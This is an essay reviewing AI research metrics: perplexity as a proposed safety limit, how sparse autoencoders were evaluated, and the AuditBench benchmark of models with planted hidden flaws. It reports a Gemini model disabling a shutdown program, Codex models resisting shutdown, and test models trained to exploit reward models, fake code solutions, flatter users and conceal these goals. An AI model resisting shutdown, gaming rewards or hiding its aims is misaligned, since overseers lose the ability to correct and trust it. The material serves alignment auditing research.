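Perplexity has nearly all the properties in the list when researchers use it to compare network designs. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a quite different use, in which companies would compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. He expected important new capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, though he didn't know what they would be.

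Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called pretraining loss "an excellent research tool" that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

One limitation of pretraining loss is that it doesn't measure anything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

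| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concluded that a model's loss roughly indicates the least it will be able to do, but not the most. That is enough for people comparing network designs, who want to know which design gives a better start, but people setting a safety limit need to know the most a model could do.

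Kaplan also objects that a developer under a limit could easily change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute. A limit on pretraining might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

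Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an extreme example of gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Researchers trust perplexity because it is hard to get a low value without predicting text well. But if a rule limited how low a model's perplexity could be, a company would want a high value, which is easy to get by predicting text badly.

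The limit would also need figures that are comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens, each with probability 1/4, its perplexity per token is 4. Companies could fix this by calculating perplexity per character, but they would also have to use the same text, and at present each uses its own. A researcher comparing two network designs can avoid the problem by using the same tokens and text for both.

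Ivanov estimated how much a limit on pretraining improvements could slow progress. He fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best of these models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of the progress would have continued with perplexity held constant (the plausible range was 35 to 75 per cent). A limit could therefore slow progress by about half at most. The effect might be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

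Slowing progress by half would still be a large effect, and Pachocki never proposed relying on perplexity alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but still thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures. Kaplan also wanted to track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He was right that perplexity would be a poor limit by itself. His objections don't apply when network designers use perplexity, because the designers hold most other things constant and gain nothing from a bad score.

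### When the properties conflict

No metric can have all nine properties in full. Hendrycks and Woodside want a benchmark to stay the same for years, so that people can compare new results with old ones. Saxon and colleagues want tests that generate new examples each time, because systems can memorise a fixed set and scores on it eventually stop rising. Epoch AI's index is a compromise that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, but people who use it have to trust the statistics that join the benchmarks together.

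Making a task easier can make it a less valid measure of progress. The Loebner contest's organisers had to restrict the conversations to give programs any chance, and the restrictions made tricks more effective. Partial credit causes a similar problem because it gives people more ways to score points without completing the task.

A metric that is easy to measure repeatedly is also easier to game, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a researcher tries 100 changes to a system that gets half of 1,000 questions right, and none of the changes has any effect. Each score will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points through chance. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 changes will appear to improve the score by about four points. The researcher would then report an advance that doesn't exist, and a faster test would only lead to that mistake sooner.

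The speech recognition contests of the late 1980s dealt with this conflict by counting only official evaluations as results, no matter how often researchers tested their own systems in between.

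## What did interpretability learn from the numbers it optimised?

Interpretability researchers have already used scores that were finely graded and easy to compute and repeat. From late 2023, many of them built sparse autoencoders, and for about a year they judged these tools mainly by two numbers. The numbers improved steadily, but it was much harder to tell whether the tools were becoming more useful.

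### Sparsity and reconstruction

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a long list of numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is that the network stores more concepts than the list has entries by giving each concept its own pattern across the whole list, with only a few concepts active at once.

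A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those patterns, which researchers call features. It learns a very large collection of them and rewrites each list x as a sum of a few:

$$x \approx x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here x₀ is a fixed starting point, dᵢ is the pattern for feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. At any moment, most features have an activity of zero. Ideally each feature stands for something a person would recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

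Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many such features from a small model with one layer. Other teams took up two of their measures. Sparsity, written L0, is the average number of features active on a token, and lower is better because a person has fewer to read. Loss recovered measures how well the rewritten list can stand in for the original. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

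$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rewritten}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}},$$

where each L is the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) when it runs on the rewritten activity, on its own activity, or with that activity set to zero.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 10.0 with the layer removed and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has recovered 1 − 0.4/8.0, or 95 per cent, of the loss, yet the model's perplexity has risen from about 7.4 to 11.0. The percentage also depends on the loss with the layer removed. If that had been only 4.0, the same 0.4 increase would have given a score of 80 per cent.

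In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a more meaningful unit, the compute needed to train a model that predicts text equally well. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and ran the model on its reconstructions. By the usual formula, the autoencoder recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, but the resulting model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Neither figure shows whether the missing 1.8 per cent was unneeded noise or included what a safety researcher was looking for.

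Researchers can usually improve an autoencoder's reconstruction by sacrificing sparsity, or the reverse, so they compared autoencoders by how well they reconstructed at a given sparsity. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an autoencoder could score perfectly on both and still reveal nothing about the network. An infinitely large autoencoder could have a separate feature for every possible activation vector, so it would reconstruct each one exactly with only one feature active.

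### The tanh penalty

The usual training method keeps most features inactive by adding a penalty proportional to the strength of every active feature. This penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate those strengths. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a single feature whose correct strength is 1. With a penalty weight of 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + f, where f is the autoencoder's estimate of the strength. The minimum is at f = 1/2, which is half the correct value.

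Adam Jermyn and three colleagues described an attempt to fix this in the February edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They replaced the penalty on a feature of strength x with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx),$$

where A and B are adjustable constants. For weak features this is close to the usual penalty. For strong ones it levels off, so training has little to gain from shrinking them. The new autoencoders did better on sparsity and loss recovered together, often by a wide margin.

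Then the researchers looked at the features and found them much harder to interpret. Many were active very often, some on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Jermyn and his colleagues tried many settings and several design changes, but they couldn't fix the problem and put the idea aside. Olah and Jermyn later used this mistake as an example from their own team when they warned about summary statistics.

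L0 couldn't have exposed the problem because it is an average. An autoencoder with 50,000 features that are each active on one token in 1,000 has an L0 of 50, and so does one with 100 features that are each active on half of all tokens. A person could perhaps learn what a rare feature stands for, but a feature that is active half the time probably doesn't stand for anything so specific.

Four months later, in the June 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly compared standard autoencoders with two newer designs that also had more frequently active features. A standard autoencoder and one of the newer ones had almost the same L0 (38 and 37), but the standard one had 360 features active on more than one token in 1,000 and the newer one had 4,998. Cunningham and Conerly rated 100 features without knowing which autoencoder each came from, and saw no difference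 in quality. They concluded that the tanh features "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least in large autoencoders with very few features active at once.

They inferred this from other designs, so it doesn't show that the tanh autoencoders were good. But it does make the case a less clear example of inspection working better than scores. Inspection revealed something the scores hadn't, but only a more careful inspection, with the labels hidden, suggested that frequent activity wasn't always a bad sign.

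### A year of better scores

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind solved the problem of underestimated feature strengths in a different way. Their sparse autoencoder separates the choice of which features are active from the estimate of how strong they are, and applies the penalty only to the choice. With half as many active features, it reconstructed a model's activity about as well as the standard design.

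This was a large advance by the field's two numbers. The team also asked people to rate features from both designs without knowing which design each came from. The ratings were similar, and the researchers couldn't tell whether either design's features were more interpretable.

Researchers knew that the numbers were only proxies. Gao and colleagues wrote that better reconstruction at a given sparsity wasn't the goal, and tried four other measures, including whether autoencoders had features for known concepts such as sentiment. Cunningham and Conerly wrote that people should ultimately judge autoencoders by whether they help with tasks such as debugging or steering a model. But anyone with a new design could calculate L0 and reconstruction error straight away, whereas a fair test on a practical task required first setting up the task and then finding good rival methods for comparison.

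The DeepMind team later regretted relying on these scores. Nanda and colleagues wrote that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether autoencoders could make a given piece of a model's activity interpretable. They could reduce the error, but they didn't know how low it had to be for any particular purpose. The error also had no unit as easy to interpret as the degrees used for a thermometer's error.

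### Testing autoencoders on jobs

In 2025 the team published the results of a different test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals, such as understanding deception, they should already make something new possible. They wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about, and chose detecting when a user wants help with something harmful.

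The team used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. One kind, the linear probe, takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in a layer, while the other used only a few autoencoder features. The team predicted that the second kind would work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns in the training examples.

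The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests disguised with four jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking how many words a harmful text contained. For the main test, the researchers used 3,850 examples from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new kinds of innocent request.

The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new kinds. Probes that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of prompt, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations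 closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also examined the effect of the missing few per cent by training linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity. On familiar prompts the score fell by only about 0.002. On new prompts it fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the autoencoder they had trained further. So the reconstruction had lost information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but mattered much more on new ones, and nobody could have seen this from the reconstruction error.

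A single task can be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and picking out the names of basketball players. It compared probes built on autoencoder features with five ordinary methods, mostly using the model Gemma 2 9B.

With so many autoencoders to try, one was likely to win by luck. The researchers therefore chose a method for each task using only validation data, and checked whether including autoencoders among the options improved results on the final test. With plenty of clean, balanced data, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly worse than without autoencoders.

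Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoders to help more in difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and added random errors to as many as half the training labels. The autoencoders had no average advantage in any of these conditions. The researchers also tested eight tasks in which the test data differed from the training data. In one, a probe trained to recognise the phrase "living room" in English was tested on text in another language. Ordinary probes generally did better across these eight tasks.

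The researchers had wanted the autoencoders to outperform other methods, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a commentary on these experiments, they admitted that promising results had repeatedly fooled them. Each time, the autoencoder's advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons by holding related features at fixed values. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this worked less well than existing methods. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports success with holding features fixed only under certain conditions, so the earlier result may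 have had more to do with how people used the features than with the features themselves.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods can steer a model's output. For each setting, they took 500 concepts from lists of autoencoder features and tried to make two Gemma models bring a concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. Another AI model gave each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three marks, which penalises a single low one. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give zero, so a model can't score well by just repeating "Golden Gate Bridge".

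Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on examples). Autoencoders also did worse than a simple method that subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. The methods that learn from labels needed only 144 generated examples per concept, which cost Wu and colleagues less than a cent.

The negative results on probing and unlearning weren't fully independent of the DeepMind team. Nanda was also one of the researchers behind the 113 tasks, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the harmful-intent and the unlearning experiments. But these researchers had invested heavily in autoencoders and had good reason to hope for better results. *AxBench* came from a different group, mainly at Stanford, and reached a similar conclusion.

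Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, have since challenged that verdict. They used labelled data to choose features and describe what each one did, and autoencoders came close to the *AxBench* result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. This suggests that Wu and colleagues had partly measured how well people label features. Using labelled data also gives up some of the autoencoder's original appeal, which was that it needed none.

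Jørgensen and Hansen also found that high sparsity may not be crucial for successful steering. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that less sparse autoencoders made better probes. Sparsity may still make a model's activity easier for people to read, but researchers seem to have spent a lot of effort making autoencoders sparser than steering and probing required.

### What the tests could and couldn't show

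In all these jobs, the researcher already knows what to look for and can collect examples of it. Ordinary methods work well under those conditions, which puts autoencoders at a disadvantage. Autoencoders might be more useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

Smith and colleagues found such a case in their own project, where one of the best autoencoder features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting punctuation. They corrected the data before running the comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score was partly due to the autoencoder. However, Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar faults in data sets.

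Smith and colleagues also became less sure what their main result meant, and wrote that they were now confused about whether an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have had no small set of features for it. Or the model might use suitable concepts that the autoencoder had failed to learn. A practical test can therefore have the same weakness as a reconstruction score, because researchers can measure the result precisely and still not know what it implies about the tool.

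But the practical tests did let the team decide to stop giving priority to autoencoder research. Nanda and colleagues still call the tools powerful for discovering the unexpected, citing their use in exposing a model's hidden goal. But they concluded that the benefits didn't justify the amount of work the field was putting in, and they doubted that they could have reached this conclusion with any confidence from reconstruction and sparsity.

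### The North Star and the proxy task

In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues turned these lessons into general advice. A project should start from a "North Star", a goal that matters for making advanced AI go well. Researchers should then choose a proxy task that tracks this goal and try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. They should build something complicated only if these methods fail.

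Their example was a model that seemed to resist being shut down. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The North Star was being able to tell whether alarming behaviour like this is misaligned or has an innocent explanation.

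The researchers didn't begin by examining the model's internals. They read its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. They then told it that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority over the problems, and it always complied. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.)

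Nanda and colleagues let researchers follow their curiosity for a period fixed in advance. Within two weeks, the team tries to get a good idea of whether a direction is working. At the end of the period, the researcher has to show that the insights make something possible on a proxy task, which they can choose after exploring. If they can't find a suitable task, they can extend the period once.

The team responded to a misleading metric by adopting a different kind of test, the proxy task. Reconstruction error compares an autoencoder's output with its input, so it involves no comparison with other methods. A proxy task allows that comparison, and a one-line prompt can outperform a method that took a year to develop. The team warns that a proxy task is fragile and not "some benchmark to blindly optimise", and advises researchers to replace it when it stops tracking the goal.

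So these tasks don't qualify as progress metrics in Marks's sense, although they can become progress metrics. For example, the unlearning experiment became part of SAEBench, a set of standard tests for autoencoders, where people can now compete on it.

### Do proxy tasks crowd out understanding?

Ngo objected to the reasoning behind the announcement. Nanda and colleagues want researchers to be able to explain how their work will help, and preferably for that help to come soon. Ngo thought this would steer people away from the most important discoveries, because it is nearly impossible to explain beforehand how those will help. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them, while considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. He later said that most of his criticism was of other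 parts of AI safety, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability significantly more principled than those.

Nanda and colleagues had anticipated this objection in their announcement. They accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and thought some of the field should continue with it, though their own team disagreed about how much of it to do. But they expected too many people to choose it, because researchers find it the most appealing. They thought that pushing the average researcher towards practical tasks would be an improvement.

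This is a reasonable reply to an argument about what the whole field should do, but it depends on how many people are doing each kind of work. Nanda and colleagues admitted that this was hard to judge, and they had only their impressions. They also mention that work on new network designs needs longer than their two-week limit, and developing a new theory of how networks learn presumably does too.

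They also argued that proxy tasks need not displace understanding, since a task can test a prediction. This reply works for researchers who already have a hypothesis, but less well for those still looking for one, which was the stage that worried Olah and Jermyn.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic had been unusually successful without following all of the advice. Nanda and colleagues described its approach as picking an interesting question and following curiosity until the answer emerged. Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way, and was wary of focusing on them too much. Nanda and colleagues agreed that this suited his five-person team but expected it wouldn't suit many of their readers. The team's record fits Ngo's view that open-ended curiosity often drives important discoveries. But Ngo was criticising the thinking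 of much of the field, while Nanda and colleagues treated Lindsey's team as an exception.

A different commenter welcomed the announcement by quoting Kuhn, who wrote that a paradigm gains its status by doing better than its rivals on "a few problems" that practitioners regard as acute. On this view, a field that solves proxy tasks is on its way to its first paradigm. But Kuhn was describing problems that a whole group of practitioners had come to see as urgent, and a task that one company's team has chosen for itself isn't yet one of them.

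### Interpretability in 2026

A year later, Lindsey's team had moved in a similar direction. Lindsey said it now concentrated on monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude models and other AI systems had been involved in real incidents, including attacks on other people's computers, and investigators needed to know what a model had been "thinking" when it acted. These urgent problems did as much as any argument about metrics to bring the team closer to practical work. The team still did some basic research on how models think and how their training generalises.

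Lindsey's reasons complicate the advice to try the simplest method first. The DeepMind team solved its shutdown puzzle by reading what Gemini had written, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, the simple methods that beat autoencoders in 2025 may stop being good enough for some tasks.

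Researchers still work on autoencoders. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) examined how to predict which features will steer a model, and the June edition introduced an autoencoder that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Whether a feature will steer a model is a more practical question than how accurately an autoencoder copies its input.

Researchers also test newer tools differently. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool called the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model is representing partway through its calculations. They compared their version with two earlier ones by how reliably each revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas may first work out that the state is Texas, so a good lens should show "Texas" before the model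 answers "Austin". Unlike a reconstruction error, a result like this has an obvious meaning. But researchers can write such questions only when they know which steps to expect, and a lens that finds those steps could still miss others that nobody predicted.

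## Can finding planted flaws measure progress in alignment auditing?

Auditors of a real model have no list of its flaws to check their findings against. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks therefore proposed using planted flaws to measure progress in auditing. He suggested that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that help an AI investigator find the hidden flaws in a standard set of test models.

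### From human teams to AI investigators

The proposal grew out of auditing games, in which one team trains a model organism and other teams try to find out what is wrong with it. For a game reported in March 2025, Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The model adopted any odd habit that it believed reward models favoured, such as recommending bottled water to travellers. It could state its goal of exploiting these errors but had learned to conceal it. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four human teams found the goal.

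A game like this can't show which tools are worth having, because there are few expert auditors, they differ in skill, and each can play only once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) tested an AI investigator on the same game. The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13 per cent of the time, and often stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

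Marks thought that most readers would notice the investigators themselves, but he considered something else far more important. Researchers could now measure what each tool contributes:

$$\text{uplift from a tool} = \text{success rate with the tool} - \text{success rate without it}.$$

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the game. The finding about training data may not carry over to real audits. Marks explained that some of the model's training documents more or less stated its secret, so an auditor who found one would understand most of it. Few real flaws come with documents that explain them. The researchers had also used the same game to develop and test the investigator.

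Marks used model diffing to show how the metric could change a researcher's work. Suppose a company trains a model on computer code with security holes, and the model becomes broadly misaligned, even on subjects unrelated to code. To test a diffing tool that compares the model with an earlier copy, the tool's makers would run an investigator many times with ordinary tools and many times with the diffing tool added, then count how often it found the misalignment in each set of runs.

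Julian Minder and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025. Their AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after extra training and inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

### How AuditBench works

AuditBench, released in March 2026, has 56 test models, compared with one in Marks's study. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, one for each combination of two planting methods and two methods of training the model to hide the behaviour.

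The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional AI system called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. When they then told one of these models that it was PRISM-4, it showed the behaviour.

At this stage, the document-trained models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9 per cent, according to the Sheshadri and colleagues announcement of the benchmark. The researchers therefore built an automated system to extract confessions and had another AI model rewrite the incriminating replies. The weaker form of training taught the model to imitate the rewritten replies. The stronger form also taught it to avoid the original confessions, and initially cut the confession rates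 to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must give ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another AI model checks whether any is right. The researchers tested the investigator with ordinary chat alone and with chat plus each of 12 tools, running each of these 13 configurations 16 times per audited model. That makes 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in all.

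This scoring is generous because an investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. All 56 models also have a planted flaw, so the score can't measure how often an investigator would report a flaw in a sound model. Someone auditing a real model would care about both kinds of error.

### Which tools helped

The announcement gave a success rate of about 37 per cent for chat alone and above 50 per cent for the best tools. Sheshadri and colleagues later found an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments, with similar results.

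| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with inputs from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with inputs from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with inputs from a second AI model | 58.0% |

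Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of a reply, and text completion has it continue raw text outside any conversation. These techniques didn't help when the investigator had to think of the inputs itself, but they helped a great deal when a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs and ran them all.

One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An investigator who never claimed to work there would see nothing odd. But user sampling, which has the model write the user's messages, produced users who said they were from Anthropic, because the training data included such users. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. On models given the weaker training against confession, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs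 with the document-trained model and 14 of 16 with the conversation-trained one.

Tools that read or change a model's internals had mixed results. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. They made little difference on conversation-trained models with the same weaker training, and they lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Some of this contrast may arise because the researchers tuned the tools on 12 models that all had the weaker training.

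How researchers planted a flaw affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool did. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, but its overall average of 58.0 per cent implies that it succeeded in only about 31 per cent of runs on conversation-trained ones. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone. An overall ranking of tools therefore depends on the mix of test models, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind best resembles future AI systems.

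### The tool-to-agent gap

Running the full investigation is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator. They ran the tool on fixed inputs and had an AI model judge whether the outputs pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

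Investigators often underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. When investigators used prefilling, they tended to supply opening words that the model would probably have said anyway.

A tool can also distract the investigator from a better approach. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up the false leads. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about sabotage, and investigators who read its reports questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. Investigators with the reports found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without them. But the reports did help investigators recognise a model that gives in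 to users who are wrong, which they did in 41 runs instead of 17.

Finally, an investigator can have the right evidence and miss what it means. When a sparse autoencoder was used on a model that faked programming solutions, it showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. In response, the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for the cheating. Someone who already knows the answer can easily see that the features are relevant, so testing only a tool's output can make the tool look more useful than it is.

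Only comparing whole investigations with and without the tool can reveal this gap. Finding it answers part of Fabien Roger's objection to the auditing agents. In the discussion under *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, he argued that researchers who knew the answer had got a fairly good sense, without the agents, of which methods worked. On AuditBench, that sense would have been wrong for several tools.

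The gap may be due as much to Claude Haiku 4.5 as to the tools. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, pointed out that a tool might greatly help an AI investigator by making up for its lack of persistence, but add little for people, who could try harder. A tool might also help a more capable investigator more than it helped this one, because the better investigator could use evidence that this one wasted. Researchers could check by repeating the comparison with a stronger model.

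### Do small gains mean anything?

Roger also expected a method's score on any one test model to be close to 0 or 100 per cent. If so, a tool that raises an investigator's score from 50 to 60 per cent hardly matters. He wanted researchers to look for flaws that existing methods never find, and then for techniques that nearly always find them. Marks replied that he probably took the continuous score more seriously than Roger did.

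Some AuditBench results look as Roger predicted. When a model had been trained on documents to be sceptical about AI regulation, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the best tools. With a sparse autoencoder, however, it found the behaviour in eight of 16, so intermediate scores do occur.

Even if every score were 0 or 100, the average over 56 models would still rise gradually, by about 1.8 points for each newly solved model. A ten-point gain would mean that the tool had solved five or six more models. Roger's objection is therefore weak against the average as a measure of progress, but it is a good reason to publish results for each behaviour. A tool that always found one behaviour that nothing else could find, and had no other effect, would add only about seven points, but real auditors might value it more than a tool that added ten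 points by finding flattery more reliably.

He also expected the performance of auditing methods to vary far more between test models than it does between benchmarks in ordinary AI research, where progress on one benchmark usually goes with progress on others. The large effect of training method supports this expectation.

Researchers have begun to use the benchmark as Marks intended. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes these models describe what they have learned. With this add-on, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best tool that reads a model's internals.

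That six-point lead is hard to interpret now, because the best older tool scores 58.0 per cent in the corrected results. Someone would have to run the add-on and competing tools on the same version of the models to know how much of the lead remains.

A low score may also reflect a poor implementation rather than the limits of that kind of tool. Honesty steering was the worst option in the table. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) presents a redesigned version with success rates of about 83 to 91 per cent on the document-trained models, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original version and 42 to 44 per cent without steering. A difference this large is unlikely to be noise, but it comes only from the models that are easier to audit. Abandoning honesty steering because of its original score would have been a mistake.

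### The cost of good test models

Marks estimated that the model for the first auditing game took 8 to 12 person-months to build, with about 30 per cent of that spent developing the method of training on invented documents. He guessed that he could build another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 person-months. Greenblatt had heard that building good test models was "a huge pain", and Marks confirmed it. Roger considered building them the hardest and most important part of the work.

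Sheshadri and colleagues used automated pipelines to build dozens of models, so the effort of building them is a weaker objection than it was in 2025. Checking the models is still hard. The error in the training data taught some models to continue past their own answer and invent the user's reply. This fault appeared in 20.3 per cent of the transcripts the researchers sampled, almost all from models with the stronger training against confession. In the worst model, it appeared in 66.3 per cent of test responses before the correction and 0.6 per cent afterwards.

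An investigator who misses a planted flaw hasn't necessarily done badly, because the model may hardly show it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) planned to use the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3 14B. They first checked how clearly each one showed its behaviour compared with the original Qwen model, and went ahead with seven.

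Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that a test model should show the planted behaviour, remain as capable as the original and produce equally natural answers. They list AuditBench among the projects that reported only how often the planted behaviour appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues have since tested three retrained models, which kept 95.4 per cent of the original's performance at following instructions but sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic. Nobody has reported the same checks for all 56 AuditBench models.

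### Planted flaws and natural ones

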